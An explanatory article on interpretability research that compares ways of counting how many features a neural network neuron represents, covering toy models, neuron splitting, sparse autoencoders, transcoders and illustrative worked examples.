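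They call the set of neurons that computes a clause its feature channel. Every neuron in the set has positive weights for all the variables in the clause and a negative bias. For example, with weights of 1 and a bias of −1, a neuron computes ReLU(x₃ + x₁₁ − 1), which is 1 if both variables are 1 and 0 if either is 0. The next layer adds up the outputs of the whole set, so a false signal on one neuron has less effect.

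Channels have to overlap once there are enough features. Sixteen neurons can hold four separate channels of four neurons each, so a fifth channel of that size must share neurons with the others. But Adler and colleagues also found avoidable overlap. They trained a network with 16 hidden neurons on eight two-variable clauses. In a representative run, the channels for three of the clauses had six, four and five neurons, and one neuron belonged to all three. Another neuron responded to four of the eight clauses.

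The network can still distinguish the clauses because their channels overlap only partly. When x₃ and x₁₁ are both true, they activate all six neurons of their channel. When x₃ and x₄, which belong to different clauses, are both true, they jointly activate only two of those six. A neuron with a negative output weight then cancels the remaining signal.

This network had twice as many neurons as features, so each clause could have had its own neuron. Adler and colleagues suggest that training rarely finds such a solution because solutions with overlapping channels are far more numerous. There are roughly 5 × 10⁸ ways to assign eight clauses to separate neurons out of 16, and about 10²⁶ ways to assign each clause any four of the 16. Many of the latter wouldn't compute the formula correctly, and they present this explanation as a hypothesis that still needs evidence. It differs from the account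 of Lecomte and colleagues in that it relies on shared solutions being the most common kind near a random starting point and doesn't require any neuron to start with an advantage.

Their measurements during training fit either account. In a network with 32 hidden neurons and four clauses of four variables, the signs of the starting weights were random, so a given neuron had four positive weights for a given clause about one time in 16. Among neurons with positive output weights, this pattern became much more common during the first pass through the data and stopped spreading after the second. Because these measurements are averages over all clauses and neurons, we can't tell from them whether the neurons that happened to start with the right signs are the ones that ended up in the channel.

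As the number of clauses grows, each clause's channel contains fewer neurons. Adler and colleagues explain this with a packing argument for networks with 32 inputs and four-variable clauses. About half of the hidden neurons have positive output weights, and each of these has about 16 positive input weights, enough for four clauses that share no variables. In a layer of 32 neurons, the 16 with positive output weights therefore have room for 16 × 4 = 64 clause placements, which allows two neurons per clause with 32 clauses and one with 64. The trained networks came close to both figures, and their errors began to accumulate when the average number of neurons per clause fell below about two.

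By the summing rule, the feature count in such a full layer stays near four per positive neuron, however many clauses the formula has. Adding features makes the channels smaller instead of raising the counts. The counts are limited because about half of the weights must stay negative for a neuron to distinguish four true variables in one clause from four true variables in different clauses.

### Splitting neurons to separate features

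If sharing neurons harms a network, separating the features should improve it. Kong, Subramanian, Adler, Alistarh, Shavit and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters* by splitting neurons. They first trained a layer of eight neurons on a formula with eight clauses of four variables each. They then replaced each neuron with two, divided its 32 input weights between them, and gave both a copy of its output weight. To offset the extra output weights, they removed the smallest weights until the number of non-zero weights was the same as before. They then continued to train the split networks and the original for the same time.

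In one version, the split kept the four variables of each clause together. In the other, it was random.

| Network | Neurons | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 8 | 78.7% |
| Split at random | 16 | 88.7% |
| Split by clause | 16 | 99.4% |

Half of the examples satisfy the formula, so guessing would score 50%.

The original network had enough neurons to give each clause its own. One neuron with four positive weights and a suitable bias can detect one clause, so eight neurons can compute the whole formula. Kong and colleagues describe the network as limited by features sharing neurons, and its weights do show clear patterns for some clauses and blurred ones for others. But since a solution without sharing was available, the sharing came from the particular solution that training found, as in the examples of incidental polysemanticity.

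Their theory estimates how much a random split reduces collisions. It counts a collision whenever one neuron has connections to all the variables of two clauses, whether or not it has learned either clause. In the original layer, every neuron is connected to every variable, so each of the r neurons has a collision for every pair of clauses. After a split into α parts, each neuron keeps a fraction 1/α of its connections. Two clauses of k variables have 2k variables in total, and the probability that a neuron keeps all of them is about α^(−2k). There are now α times as many neurons, so the number of collisions changes by a factor of

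α × α^(−2k) = α^(−(2k−1))

For α = 2 and k = 4, this is 1/128. Eight clauses form 28 pairs, so the original layer has 8 × 28 = 224 collisions, and the formula predicts fewer than two after the split. The formula is an approximation that assumes many input variables. An exact calculation for 32 variables gives about 0.5.

A random split can also separate a clause's variables. A neuron can compute a clause only if it keeps all k of the clause's variables, which happens with a probability of about α^(−k). The paper shows that every clause probably survives in at least one neuron if the original layer has more than α^(k−1) ln(C/ε) neurons, where C is the number of clauses and ε is the accepted risk of losing one. With eight clauses and a 10% risk, that comes to 35 neurons, but the network in the experiment had eight. Under the theory's assumptions, each clause had about a 44% chance of surviving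 in no neuron, which may be why the random split did so much worse than the split by clause.

Even so, the randomly split network gained ten percentage points. A random split uses no information about the clauses, so the gain can't come from assigning the right variables to the right neurons. Kong and colleagues conclude that having fewer collisions is a main cause of the improvement. Their measurements from shorter runs on the same task support this. The total capacity of the features, as defined by Scherlis and colleagues, was 3.9 in the original network, 6.8 after a random split and 7.0 after a split by clause.

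Splitting also makes the layer wider and its connections sparser, and either change could help for other reasons. As a control, the researchers built networks with the same number of neurons and non-zero weights, but chose each neuron's connections independently, so two halves of a split neuron could keep the same input. They tested these on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, using features from a pretrained image model as inputs. With eight original neurons, accuracy was 57.8% without a split, 64.8% for the control and 65.8% for the random split, so the control achieved seven of the random split's eight percentage points of improvement. With 32 or 64 neurons, the control was slightly less accurate than the original network, while the random split was slightly more accurate.

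Kong and colleagues take the control's weaker results as evidence that the gain comes from fewer collisions and not from width alone. But their collision formula assumes independently chosen connections, so it predicts about the same fall in collisions for the control as for the random split. The comparison shows that dividing the inputs without overlap gives some additional benefit, but it doesn't separate the effect of fewer collisions from those of width and sparsity.

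These networks are all small, and the researchers did not test transformers. The benefit also shrinks as layers get wider. In their main CIFAR-100 experiment, a random split added 18.6 percentage points to a network with four neurons and 0.1 to one with 128.

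## Deciding what counts as one feature

Suppose a neuron in a language model fires on "bank" in sentences about rivers, on "bank" in sentences about money, and on Latin legal phrases such as "habeas corpus". Its feature count can be one, two or three, depending on a rule the researcher chooses before measuring anything.

| Rule | Features | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Each meaning is a feature | River banks; money banks; legal Latin | 3 |
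| Each word form or type of phrase is a feature | The word "bank"; legal Latin | 2 |
| Related subjects form one feature | Rivers; finance and law | 2 |
| A feature must also affect the output | Legal Latin | 1 |
| Anything typical of legal documents is one feature | Legal documents | 1 |

The two rules that give a count of one do so only under further assumptions. The output rule gives one if changing the neuron's activation alters the model's predictions only after legal Latin. The legal-document rule gives one if the river sentences all come from land deeds and the money sentences all come from loan agreements. The two rules that give a count of two group the inputs differently, so researchers can agree on the number of features and still disagree about which features the neuron responds to.

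### Related meanings and broad features

A neuron is polysemantic only if its features are unrelated, but relatedness is a matter of degree. *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions* (Gupta and Kumar, 2025) replaces this judgement with a numerical index for image networks. The index multiplies three scores: how cleanly a neuron's top-activating images fall into clusters, how well the clusters match labelled categories, and how far apart the clusters are in meaning, as measured by CLIP, a model that places images and text in a common space. Because the scores are multiplied, a neuron whose clusters look different but mean nearly the same thing gets a low value. Other researchers can repeat this procedure exactly, but its measure of distance in meaning is only as good as CLIP's.

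How broadly to define a feature is a separate choice, and it can affect whether a small network looks more polysemantic than a large one. Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, retrained an improved version of InceptionV1 at sizes spanning a 300-fold range. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata reports that a small network may have one neuron for many kinds of car, while a larger one has neurons for specific kinds. All these neurons have a count of one if our list of features has a single entry for cars, but the small network's neuron could have a count of fifty if the list has fifty entries for types of car.

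Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, define monosemanticity only relative to a set of concepts at a stated level of detail. They point out that one token can be described in many ways. In a syllogism about Socrates, the token "Socrates" is a particular word, a person's name, the subject of a premise and a stand-in for a logical variable. A neuron that fires on it could be responding to any of these.

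### Whether firing is enough

The simplest rule counts everything that makes a neuron fire strongly. AISafety.info's *what are polysemantic neurons* accordingly defines a polysemantic neuron as one that several features can strongly activate. The causal definition of Barez and colleagues counts a distinct concept only if it strongly activates the neuron and intervening on the neuron changes the behaviour tied to that concept.

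To intervene, we might set the activation to zero and compare the model's predictions before and after. For the river sense of "bank", we would look for a change in the probability of words such as "shore", and for the money sense, we would look at words such as "loan". To turn the definition into a count, we can take the size of the largest set of distinct concepts that each meet both conditions.

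The definition leaves "distinct" and "large" undefined. Barez and colleagues describe a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information that we can recognise in different contexts, whether or not people have a name for it. They treat a financial institution and a river bank as different concepts. But their description doesn't rule out counting "bank" as a single concept, because the word form is also reusable information.

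The cutoff for "large" matters because neurons often respond weakly to additional subjects. Cammarata describes a language-model neuron that responds strongly to the Titanic and weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. A lower cutoff would include these subjects, although a rule that merges related meanings would still count one feature. There is some reason to set the cutoff high. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) found that neurons in the language model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B exert most of their influence when their activation is above its 97th percentile or below its 3rd.

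A causal count can also be too low. If other neurons carry the same information, setting one neuron to zero may change nothing even though that neuron represents the concept. Barez and colleagues give this kind of redundancy as a possible reason why removing a feature can leave a model's behaviour unchanged.

A neuron can affect the model's output on several subjects while contributing the same thing each time. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that promotes the token "John" in two unrelated prompts, one about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the other about who wrote the fourth Gospel. Counting the subjects that activate the neuron gives two features. The causal definition also gives two if intervening on the neuron changes the model's answers about both subjects. Counting what the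 neuron contributes to the output gives one, the name "John".

Shone and Dunlap found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. This rate per case doesn't give the number of concepts per neuron, because a neuron could contribute one concept in some contexts and an unrelated one in others without contributing both at once.

Tigges and colleagues count computational roles, which they call modes. They trace which earlier neurons drive a neuron and how later neurons use its output, then group cases that work alike. Most neurons had either a single mode or one that accounted for nearly all of the causal effect, though they also report some genuinely polysemantic neurons. Under this rule, two unrelated subjects can count as one feature if the network processes them the same way.

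### When the shared property is a word

Most words have more than one meaning, so a neuron that detects a word will fire on several meanings. In *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, Ait Hou and Hwa (2026) measured how much this contributes to the overlap that researchers attribute to superposition. They chose two clearly different senses for each of 407 English nouns and verbs from SemCor, a collection of texts in which people have labelled the sense of each word. They compared a model's MLP activations at the target word in four kinds of sentence pair.

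| | Same meaning | Different meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Same word | "Bank" (money) in both | "Bank" (money) and "bank" (river) |
| Different words | "Bank" and a synonym | Two unrelated words |

In all nine transformers the researchers tested, from 110 million to 70 billion parameters, two senses of one word produced more similar activations than synonyms did. In the largest model, the average cosine similarity was 0.117 for the same word with different meanings and 0.076 for synonyms. If neurons mainly encoded meaning, synonyms would have the higher similarity.

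They express the difference as a ratio:

R = (same word, different meaning − different word, same meaning) / (same word, same meaning − different word, different meaning)

Each term is an average similarity. A positive R means that sharing a word produces more overlap than sharing a meaning. In GPT-2, R falls from 0.74 in the first layer to 0.29 in the last. R is already 0.71 for the token vectors before any layer has processed them, and it stays below 0.71 from the second layer on. Much of the overlap in GPT-2 may therefore come from the input, with later layers gradually separating the senses.

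For individual neurons, Ait Hou and Hwa take the difference between a neuron's average activations on the two senses and divide it by the pooled standard deviation. If our neuron averages 2.0 on river banks and 1.9 on money banks, with a pooled standard deviation of 0.5, the result is 0.2. They call a neuron sense-blind if this value is below 0.5 and the neuron's activation is above the median, and sense-selective if the value is above 2. Fewer than 1% of the neurons in any GPT-2 layer are sense-selective for a typical word.

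Among neurons that standard scores flag as polysemantic, about 57% of the pairs of activating inputs shared a word form. This is a share of input pairs, not neurons, and it covers only inputs containing words with several senses, so it does not estimate how much of all polysemanticity is due to word forms. When the researchers corrected the scores for word-form overlap, only 6.5% of the flagged neurons in one middle layer of GPT-2, and an average of 10.4% across layers, lost the label. They consider these figures lower bounds because the correction covers only the 50 strongest word-form detectors for each word.

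SAEs do not remove the problem. Depending on the layer, between 18% and 32% of the latents active for a word in GPT-2 responded about equally to both of its senses. In the first layer, a word activated an average of 33.6 latents in an SAE with about 32,000 latents, and 10.4 of them responded about equally to both senses. In an SAE four times as large, these averages were 31.5 and 9.8.

A latent can fail to distinguish a word's senses without detecting the word itself. Ait Hou and Hwa highlight one latent that failed to distinguish the senses of 232 different words, and interpret it as encoding word form. But it was active on 47.5% of all inputs, far too often to identify any one word.

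A substitution test is more direct. If our neuron fires on "bank" but not on "lender" or "riverside", we have no reason to count two meanings, and the feature is the word form. If it also fires on "lender" and "riverside" where "bank" is absent, the case for two features is much stronger.

### How a larger dictionary changes the count

When researchers count latents, what counts as one feature depends partly on the SAE. Feature splitting occurs when one latent in a small SAE becomes several narrower ones in a larger SAE. Suppose our neuron has an entry of 0.50 in the direction of a "bank" latent and 0.40 in that of a "legal Latin" latent. With a threshold of 0.3, its count is two. A larger SAE might replace the "bank" latent with "investment bank" and "river bank", with entries of 0.45 and 0.42. The count is now three, although the neuron's weights and activations haven't changed.

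Barez and colleagues note that splitting can help or hurt. It may separate two meanings that a single latent had mixed, or it may produce a latent that fires on the token "bank" in any context. Such a latent adds to the feature count without separating any meanings.

The size of the SAE can greatly change the average number of features per neuron. For the 512 neurons of Bricken and colleagues, the average would be 1 with their smallest SAE and 256 with their largest, if every latent is in use and counts only toward its main neuron. Neither number is automatically right, for the reason Zhang and Wang give in their argument about granularity. An SAE with too few latents must leave out concepts or combine them, while one with too many has unused latents or several for the same concept. Nobody knows the right number of concepts for a layer of a real language model.

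Splitting also makes feature counts look more uneven across neurons. If an SAE splits every feature into five latents that stay on the same neuron, the standard deviation of the counts is more than twice that of a chance baseline with the same average, as it was for features that came in groups of five. A researcher could mistake this extra spread for evidence of a group of special neurons, when it comes only from counting each feature five times.

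Absorption is a different error. Barez and colleagues give the example of a latent for words starting with S that does not fire on "short" because a latent for "short" fires instead. The "short" latent has absorbed part of the general latent's direction, which can change the number of features counted for any neuron that carries the general feature.

Say the neuron's entry is 0.6 in the direction for "starts with S" and 0 in the direction for "short", and the two directions are perpendicular and have length one. If the "short" latent absorbs 0.7 of the general direction, its new direction at length one is

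(short + 0.7 × starts with S) / √(1 + 0.7²)

The neuron's entry in this direction is 0.42/1.22, or 0.34. This exceeds the threshold of 0.3, so the count includes a second feature that the neuron doesn't encode. Counting from activity produces a similar error. The neuron fires on "short" because the word starts with S, but the active latent is the one for "short".

Merging the specific latent back into the general one is not a safe fix, because it would attach many wrong tokens to the general feature. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation in Sparse Autoencoders*, examined SAEs for the language model Gemma-2-2B. In one SAE, the latent for the letter S missed 682 tokens that start with S. A latent for the fragment "st" fired on 306 of them, but it also fired on "estanding". Across the absorbing latents they studied,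 about half of the activating tokens did not start with the relevant letter.

The degree of absorption depends on how many latents can be active at once in the SAE. As this number increased, the probability that the general latent was active alongside the specific one rose from 0.41 to 0.99. Two SAEs with the same number of latents can therefore give different feature counts.

### Could the meanings have something in common?

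A researcher may count two or more features for a neuron only because they have missed what its inputs share. AISafety.info gives the usual reading of InceptionV1's cat-and-car neuron, which is that cats and cars, as far as anyone can tell, share no feature that explains its response. Cammarata, who helped to describe that neuron in 2020, now argues that it detects a V shape found in both, according to *Media Monitor*'s (2026) summary of an article in MIT Technology Review.

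The case is stronger because a tool can easily miss what inputs have in common. Some of the Titanic neuron's responses looked unrelated to ships because the tool examined only the preceding text, but the neuron was often detecting that the next word would be "boat". Cammarata's preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B treat each sign of a neuron's activation as a separate "pole". He estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. He adds that the exact shares depend on the cutoff for weak activations and on what counts as "one thing".

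Cammarata attributes much of the remaining polysemanticity to neurons extending their responses step by step during training. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", then detected "diy", and later "do it yourself". Each step makes sense, but "do it yourself" does not contain "iy". The neuron has a count of one if a history of related steps is enough to make its inputs one feature, and a higher count if all the inputs must share a property. Cammarata's explanation shows that the grouping isn't arbitrary, but not that the neuron has only one feature.

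One reply is that features that are independent in the data cannot share such a core. Suppose a common property is present in 10% of inputs, and two features occur only where it is present, each in 1% of all inputs. If nothing else links them, they occur together with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, which is ten times the 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 expected if they were independent.

The calculation fails if the features are alternatives. A use of "bank" normally has either the river sense or the money sense, so the two senses almost never occur together, but they share the word. The same is true of a V shape that belongs to a cat in one photograph and a car in another. Real features may therefore have a common core even if they rarely occur together.

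The reply works best for toy models. The ten features in *Toy Models of Superposition* were independent numbers that didn't represent anything, such as a shape or a word, yet they shared neurons when they were rare enough. Training can therefore put features with nothing in common on the same neuron, but we can't infer from this result how often that happens in a language model.

A proposed core for a real neuron needs its own test, because some description will always cover every input that activates the neuron. Zhang and colleagues treat the set of activating inputs as a concept in its own right, which makes polysemanticity relative to human vocabulary. If "whatever activates this neuron" were an acceptable concept, every neuron would count as having only one feature. To be useful, a description must predict how the neuron responds to new inputs.

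This can be hard even when a pattern seems clear. In the same study, the latent for the letter B also fired on "getBean" and "listBox", which suggests that it detects a B near the start of a token. A rule fitted to this latent scored 0.93 on held-out tokens but only 0.55 on the model's whole vocabulary, on a scale where 1 is perfect. If our invented neuron detects legal documents, it should not fire on "bank" in a fishing story, and it should fire on legal English that contains neither "bank" nor Latin. If either prediction fails, we lose the support for counting only one feature.

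### What to report with a count

A reader can interpret or repeat a feature count only if the report states the following choices. The entries for the "bank" neuron are illustrative.

| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Unit | Positive activations of one neuron |
| Distinctness | Senses of a word count once unless the neuron also fires on synonyms for each |
| Level of detail | Dictionary senses for words; broad types for phrases |
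| Evidence | Activation above the 97th percentile, plus a change in next-word predictions when the activation is set to zero |
| Inputs | Ten million tokens of English web text |
| Learned tool, if any | SAE with 32,000 latents; results from three random starts |

The choice of inputs matters because features can be rare. Zhang and Wang imagine a latent that fires only on Socrates and Los Angeles, which together make up about 0.01% of tokens. A random sample of 1,000 tokens would have about a 90% chance of containing neither, in which case the latent would appear to have no features.

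For counts based on SAEs, the report should also give the number of unused and duplicate latents and how much the result changes with the random starting weights. Barez and colleagues recommend these checks because SAEs trained on the same data often have fewer than half their latents in common. The report should also list any weight thresholds and clustering settings the procedure uses.

The most informative addition to a feature count is a second count under a competing rule. A reader who sees "three features by meaning, two by word form" can tell that the counts differ because of the word "bank", which neither number would show alone.

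## Counting from weights and learned feature lists

The most direct way to count a neuron's features is to apply a rule that turns the entries in its row of the neuron-by-feature table into a number. In a trained network, an SAE or a transcoder has to estimate the table first, so errors in the estimate carry over into the count.

### One layer under four rules

An invented layer of three neurons and five features is small enough to check by hand.

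| Neuron | F1 | F2 | F3 | F4 | F5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Q | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| R | 0 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

The common rules give these counts:

| Rule | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entries of at least 0.25 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Entries of at least 0.45 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Each feature goes to its strongest neuron | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Effective number | 1.05 | 2.6 | 3.3 |

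The strongest-neuron rule assigns each feature to the neuron with the largest entry in that feature's column. F3 therefore counts toward Q, where its entry is 0.5, but not toward R, where its entry is 0.4.

The effective number needs no cut-off. It squares each entry in the row, divides by the row's total to get a share qᵢ, and combines the shares:

qᵢ = wᵢ² / Σⱼ wⱼ², effective number = 1 / Σᵢ qᵢ²

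For Q, the squared entries are 0.01, 0.36, 0.25, 0.09 and 0.01, which add up to 0.72. Dividing each by 0.72 gives shares of 0.014, 0.5, 0.347, 0.125 and 0.014. The squares of these shares add up to 0.387, and 1/0.387 is about 2.6. A row with k equal entries and zeros elsewhere gives exactly k.

P has about one feature under every rule, but the comparison between Q and R depends on the rule. The 0.45 threshold and the strongest-neuron rule both exclude R's entries of 0.3 and 0.4, so Q and R get the same count. The other two rules include those entries and give R a higher count than Q.

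The strongest-neuron rule fixes the layer's average in advance, here at 5/3, so it measures only how the features are divided among the neurons. A neuron can also be the strongest for a feature while having only a small share of its weight. Anders found one neuron that was strongest for 475 of 32,768 latents, but for most of the latents examined, the ten largest entries together made up less than half of the squared weight.

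The effective number has the opposite weakness, because a long tail of small entries barely changes it. A neuron with one entry of 0.9 and a hundred entries of 0.05 has an effective number of 1.7. If the weak features matter to the network's output, 1.7 is far too low a count.

### Scale, chance and duplicates

A change of units also affects each rule differently. SAE researchers usually scale every feature direction to length one. If we do the same to the columns of the invented table, R's entry for F3 rises from 0.4 to 0.62, because the F3 column has length 0.64, and R's count at the 0.45 threshold rises from two to three. The strongest-neuron counts stay the same, because rescaling a column doesn't change which of its entries is largest.

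By contrast, rescaling a row can change the strongest-neuron counts but not the effective numbers, which use only shares within a row. Bricken and colleagues warn that neurons can differ in how large their activations typically are, which makes their entries hard to compare. If R's typical activation is two thirds of Q's, we might multiply R's row by 1.5 to put both neurons on the same scale. R's entry for F3 then becomes 0.6, which is higher than Q's 0.5, and the strongest-neuron counts change from 1, 2 and 2 to 1, 1 and 3.

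Bricken and colleagues ran into this problem when looking for the single neuron most similar to a feature. In a few early cases, choosing the neuron with the largest entry missed a similarity that was visible in the activations, so they preferred the neuron whose activations correlated best with the feature's over about 40 million examples. For their Arabic-script feature, that neuron responds to a mixture of non-English languages.

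Low thresholds also count entries that arise by chance. In a layer of 512 neurons, a random direction of length one has entries of typical size 1/√512, or 0.044. About 12 of them will reach 0.1, compared with 27 for the Arabic feature. At that threshold, a list of 4,096 random directions would give the average neuron a count of about 96, even though none of the directions represents a feature. At a threshold of 0.14, a random direction has fewer than one such entry on average. Researchers can repeat this calculation for the width of their own layer before choosing a threshold.

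Duplicate latents inflate the threshold and strongest-neuron counts. Zhang and Wang point out that two latents can have different encoder weights but nearly the same decoder direction, so they fire under different conditions but have nearly the same effect on the output. They argue that decoder similarity is the right test for redundancy, since two latents with different decoders cannot share an encoder in a well-trained SAE. If an SAE contained F3 twice, Q's count at the 0.25 threshold would be four. Merging latents with nearly identical decoders before counting removes this error, but it also merges latents that have distinct triggers and the same output.

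A transcoder doesn't give us the table directly, because its decoder describes the block's output, not the neurons. In Gemma 3 4B, a language model from Google, that output has 2,560 numbers per token, while the block has 10,240 neurons. With four times as many neurons as output dimensions, we can write one latent's output as a combination of neurons in infinitely many ways. We can pick a combination that uses few neurons, but the table's entries then depend on how we pick it.

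### A ratio that finds exactly monosemantic neurons

Weights don't fully determine what a neuron responds to, because its bias and activation function can suppress weak inputs. Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022), in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, therefore used responses. They switched on one feature at a time at full strength, recorded the neuron's activation h for each, and computed

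r = largest h / (sum of all positive h)

A neuron that responds to only one feature has r = 1. If we treat the rows of the invented table as responses, r is 0.9/1.1 = 0.82 for P, 0.38 for Q and 0.33 for R. If we then add a bias of −0.2 to each neuron and apply a ReLU, P's weak responses become zero and its r becomes exactly 1, while r rises to 0.5 for Q and 0.4 for R.

The ratio r gives a minimum feature count rather than an exact one. No response is larger than the largest, so a neuron must respond to at least 1/r features. The ratio gives little information about the maximum, since a ratio of 0.9 could come from one additional feature or from a hundred very weak ones.

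Jermyn and colleagues tested networks on a task with 512 features, each present in one of every 64 inputs. They compressed the features into 64 numbers with a fixed random projection and trained a network, usually with 1,024 neurons, to recover them. They called a neuron monosemantic if its ratio was above 0.999, meaning that all its responses other than the largest made up less than 0.1% of the total.

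They describe the exact cut-off as arbitrary. It has little effect because the ratios spike sharply at 1, where neurons are precisely monosemantic. In one network, 503 features had a single monosemantic neuron and five had two, so 513 of the 1,024 neurons passed. The remaining four features had neurons with ratios between 0.9 and 0.999. A looser cut-off would add those neurons without changing the overall result.

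Networks trained at different learning rates reached the same loss with very different numbers of monosemantic neurons. The monosemantic ones had moderately negative biases, as in the calculation for P. Starting the biases at about −1 and letting them decay towards zero produced highly monosemantic networks at every learning rate tried on this task.

Even these networks still had a small group of neurons that responded to most of the features. The group had slightly more neurons than there were input dimensions, with 65 for 64 dimensions, 33 for 32 and 130 for 128. Jermyn and colleagues worked out that together these neurons mainly compute one linear function, which adjusts the confidence of the network's output. A threshold count could still assign hundreds of features to each of them.

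A neuron that never fires gets a ratio of 0, because the researchers add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. It then looks extremely polysemantic even though it has no features. The ratio also ignores the overall size of a neuron's responses, so neurons with tiny weights count as much as important ones. Both problems are easy to fix by listing such neurons separately. The method also requires inputs that contain exactly one known feature, which is a harder limitation because we can build such inputs for a toy model but not for a language model.

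### Effective features per neuron, averaged over a layer

A published figure for "features per neuron" may not describe any individual neuron. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, define one that applies to a whole layer. They run a sample of data through the layer and its SAE, add up each latent's activation over the sample, and divide by the total for all latents to get a share pᵢ. They then compute

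H = −Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ, F = e^H, ψ = F / N

H is the entropy of the shares, F is the number of effective features, and N is the number of neurons. If k latents are equally active and the rest never fire, F equals k. Rare or weak latents each add less than one to F.

In the invented layer, five equally active features give F = 5 and ψ = 5/3, or about 1.67. If F1 accounts for half of all activation and the other four features for an eighth each, H is ln 4, so F = 4 and ψ is about 1.33. Neither calculation uses any of the 15 entries in the table. Moving every feature onto one neuron would leave ψ unchanged if the activation shares stayed the same, so ψ cannot show which neurons are crowded.

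Bereska and colleagues intend ψ to measure superposition. A value above 1 means that a layer represents more effective features than it has neurons. A layer can be polysemantic without superposition. In the layer with two features rotated by 45 degrees, each neuron has a count of two, but if the features are equally active, F is 2 and ψ is 1.

The average threshold count could rise even as ψ falls. Dropout, a training method that switches off neurons at random, reduced the number of effective features by up to half in small networks. Bereska and colleagues suggest that each feature then needs several neurons as a safeguard, which leaves room for fewer features. If so, the number of neurons per feature rises as the number of features falls, and by the summing rule this could raise the average threshold count.

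To check the measure, Bereska and colleagues trained 100 toy networks that compress 20 features into five neurons, then trained SAEs with 40 latents on each. The values of ψ from the SAEs correlated at 0.94 with reference values computed from the toy networks' own weights. A rival measure based on total squared weight also worked on the toy networks' weights but failed on the SAEs' weights, giving values of 0.1 to 0.7 where 1 to 4 was expected. Bereska and colleagues distrust SAE weights here because the sparsity penalty changes their size and because a latent that never fires still has weights. Latents that never fire are a problem for other weight-based counts too, so it makes sense to drop them before applying any of the rules above.

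In an early MLP layer of the language model Pythia-70M, 21,000 latents were active at least once, but weighting them by activity gave an effective number of 5,600. The result still depends on the SAE. In a network with 64 hidden neurons, F levelled off as the SAE grew if the sparsity penalty was strong enough, but kept growing if the penalty was weak. Bereska and colleagues therefore recommend comparing ψ only between networks measured with the same SAE settings.

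We can adapt the entropy formula to single neurons by applying it to the shares of squared weight in a row. This gives 1.1, 3.0 and 3.6 for P, Q and R, slightly more than their effective numbers above, because entropy counts small entries more heavily.

### Matching latents to neurons

With a transcoder, we can instead count each neuron's neuron-aligned latents, those whose encoder and decoder both match the neuron's own directions. Shabalin and Piotrowski had to work out those directions for gated neurons. At high activations, a gated neuron responds to approximately one input direction for each sign of its activation, and they calculate both directions from the neuron's two sets of input weights. Its output direction reverses when the sign changes.

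In a public transcoder with 262,000 latents for layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, neurons with at least one match had a median of two matches and a mean of 2.5. The two matches usually cover the two signs, so the typical count is about one if each sign is treated as a separate unit.

They also trained transcoders of different sizes on the same layer and measured how many neurons had a match. The transcoders use a TopK rule, which keeps a fixed number of the most active latents for each token and sets the rest to zero. The comparison uses only decoder directions, so it is more lenient than matching both encoder and decoder directions.

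| Minimum cosine similarity | 32k latents | 128k | 256k | 1M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 86.0% | 94.1% | 96.4% | 96.7% |
| 0.7 | 78.3% | 89.9% | 93.3% | 93.0% |
| 0.9 | 55.9% | 78.1% | 86.0% | 84.6% |

At a threshold of 0.7, the share of neurons with a match rises from 78% to 93% as the transcoder gains latents, then levels off. A small transcoder therefore gives many neurons a count of zero only because it has too few latents.

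Neurons can have many features even when a high share of them are matched. Matching counts features that are near-copies of a neuron and leaves out every feature that the neuron shares with several others. In the invented layer, with columns of length one, a minimum cosine similarity of 0.7 gives P, Q and R counts of 1, 2 and 2. At 0.9 the counts are 1, 0 and 1, although Q has three features by the 0.25 threshold. A feature spread evenly over 27 neurons has a cosine similarity of 0.19 with each, so it wouldn't match any of them.

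This method leaves most latents out of the count. In the public transcoder for layer 22, only 8.9% of the latents had a cosine similarity above 0.6 with one neuron on both sides. These latents were far more active than the others and accounted for 64% of all latent activations, but about 150,000 latents that fired at least once don't count toward any neuron.

A learned feature list can undercount a neuron's features, as one of Shabalin and Piotrowski's case studies shows. When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", three neurons in layer 22 are active, and none of them is specific to that colour. Neuron 5039 fires on "red" and "transparent", neuron 7405 on various colours, and neuron 10102 on similar-looking tokens such as "red" and "ted". The public transcoder has a latent that matches neuron 5039, but this latent responds to the same mixture of "red" and "transparent", so it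 adds only one to the neuron's feature count even though the neuron responds to at least two unrelated things.

Another transcoder separated the meanings. It had two latents that fired most strongly only on "red", and the decoder of one was close to

0.68 × neuron 5039 + 0.38 × neuron 7405 + 0.15 × neuron 10100 + 0.09 × neuron 4137

Neither latent qualified as a match for neuron 5039, so matching would ignore both. A threshold of 0.25 on these coefficients would add the latent to the counts of neurons 5039 and 7405. The threshold rule comes closer here to what we want from a feature count, although Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure whether the model represents such combinations as features.

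Matching latents also account for only part of a neuron's activity. In layer 22, they typically fired about a third as often as their neurons, so a latent can have nearly the same weights as a neuron and still leave most of the neuron's weaker activations unexplained.

The number of matches also depends on how the encoders are initialized. When Shabalin and Piotrowski initialized them as slightly noisy copies of neuron directions, the share of encoders with a cosine similarity above 0.5 to some neuron rose from 11% to 92%. The transcoder reached the same loss as before, so we can't use the loss alone to decide which of the two feature lists gives the right count for a neuron.

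### Counts under another random seed

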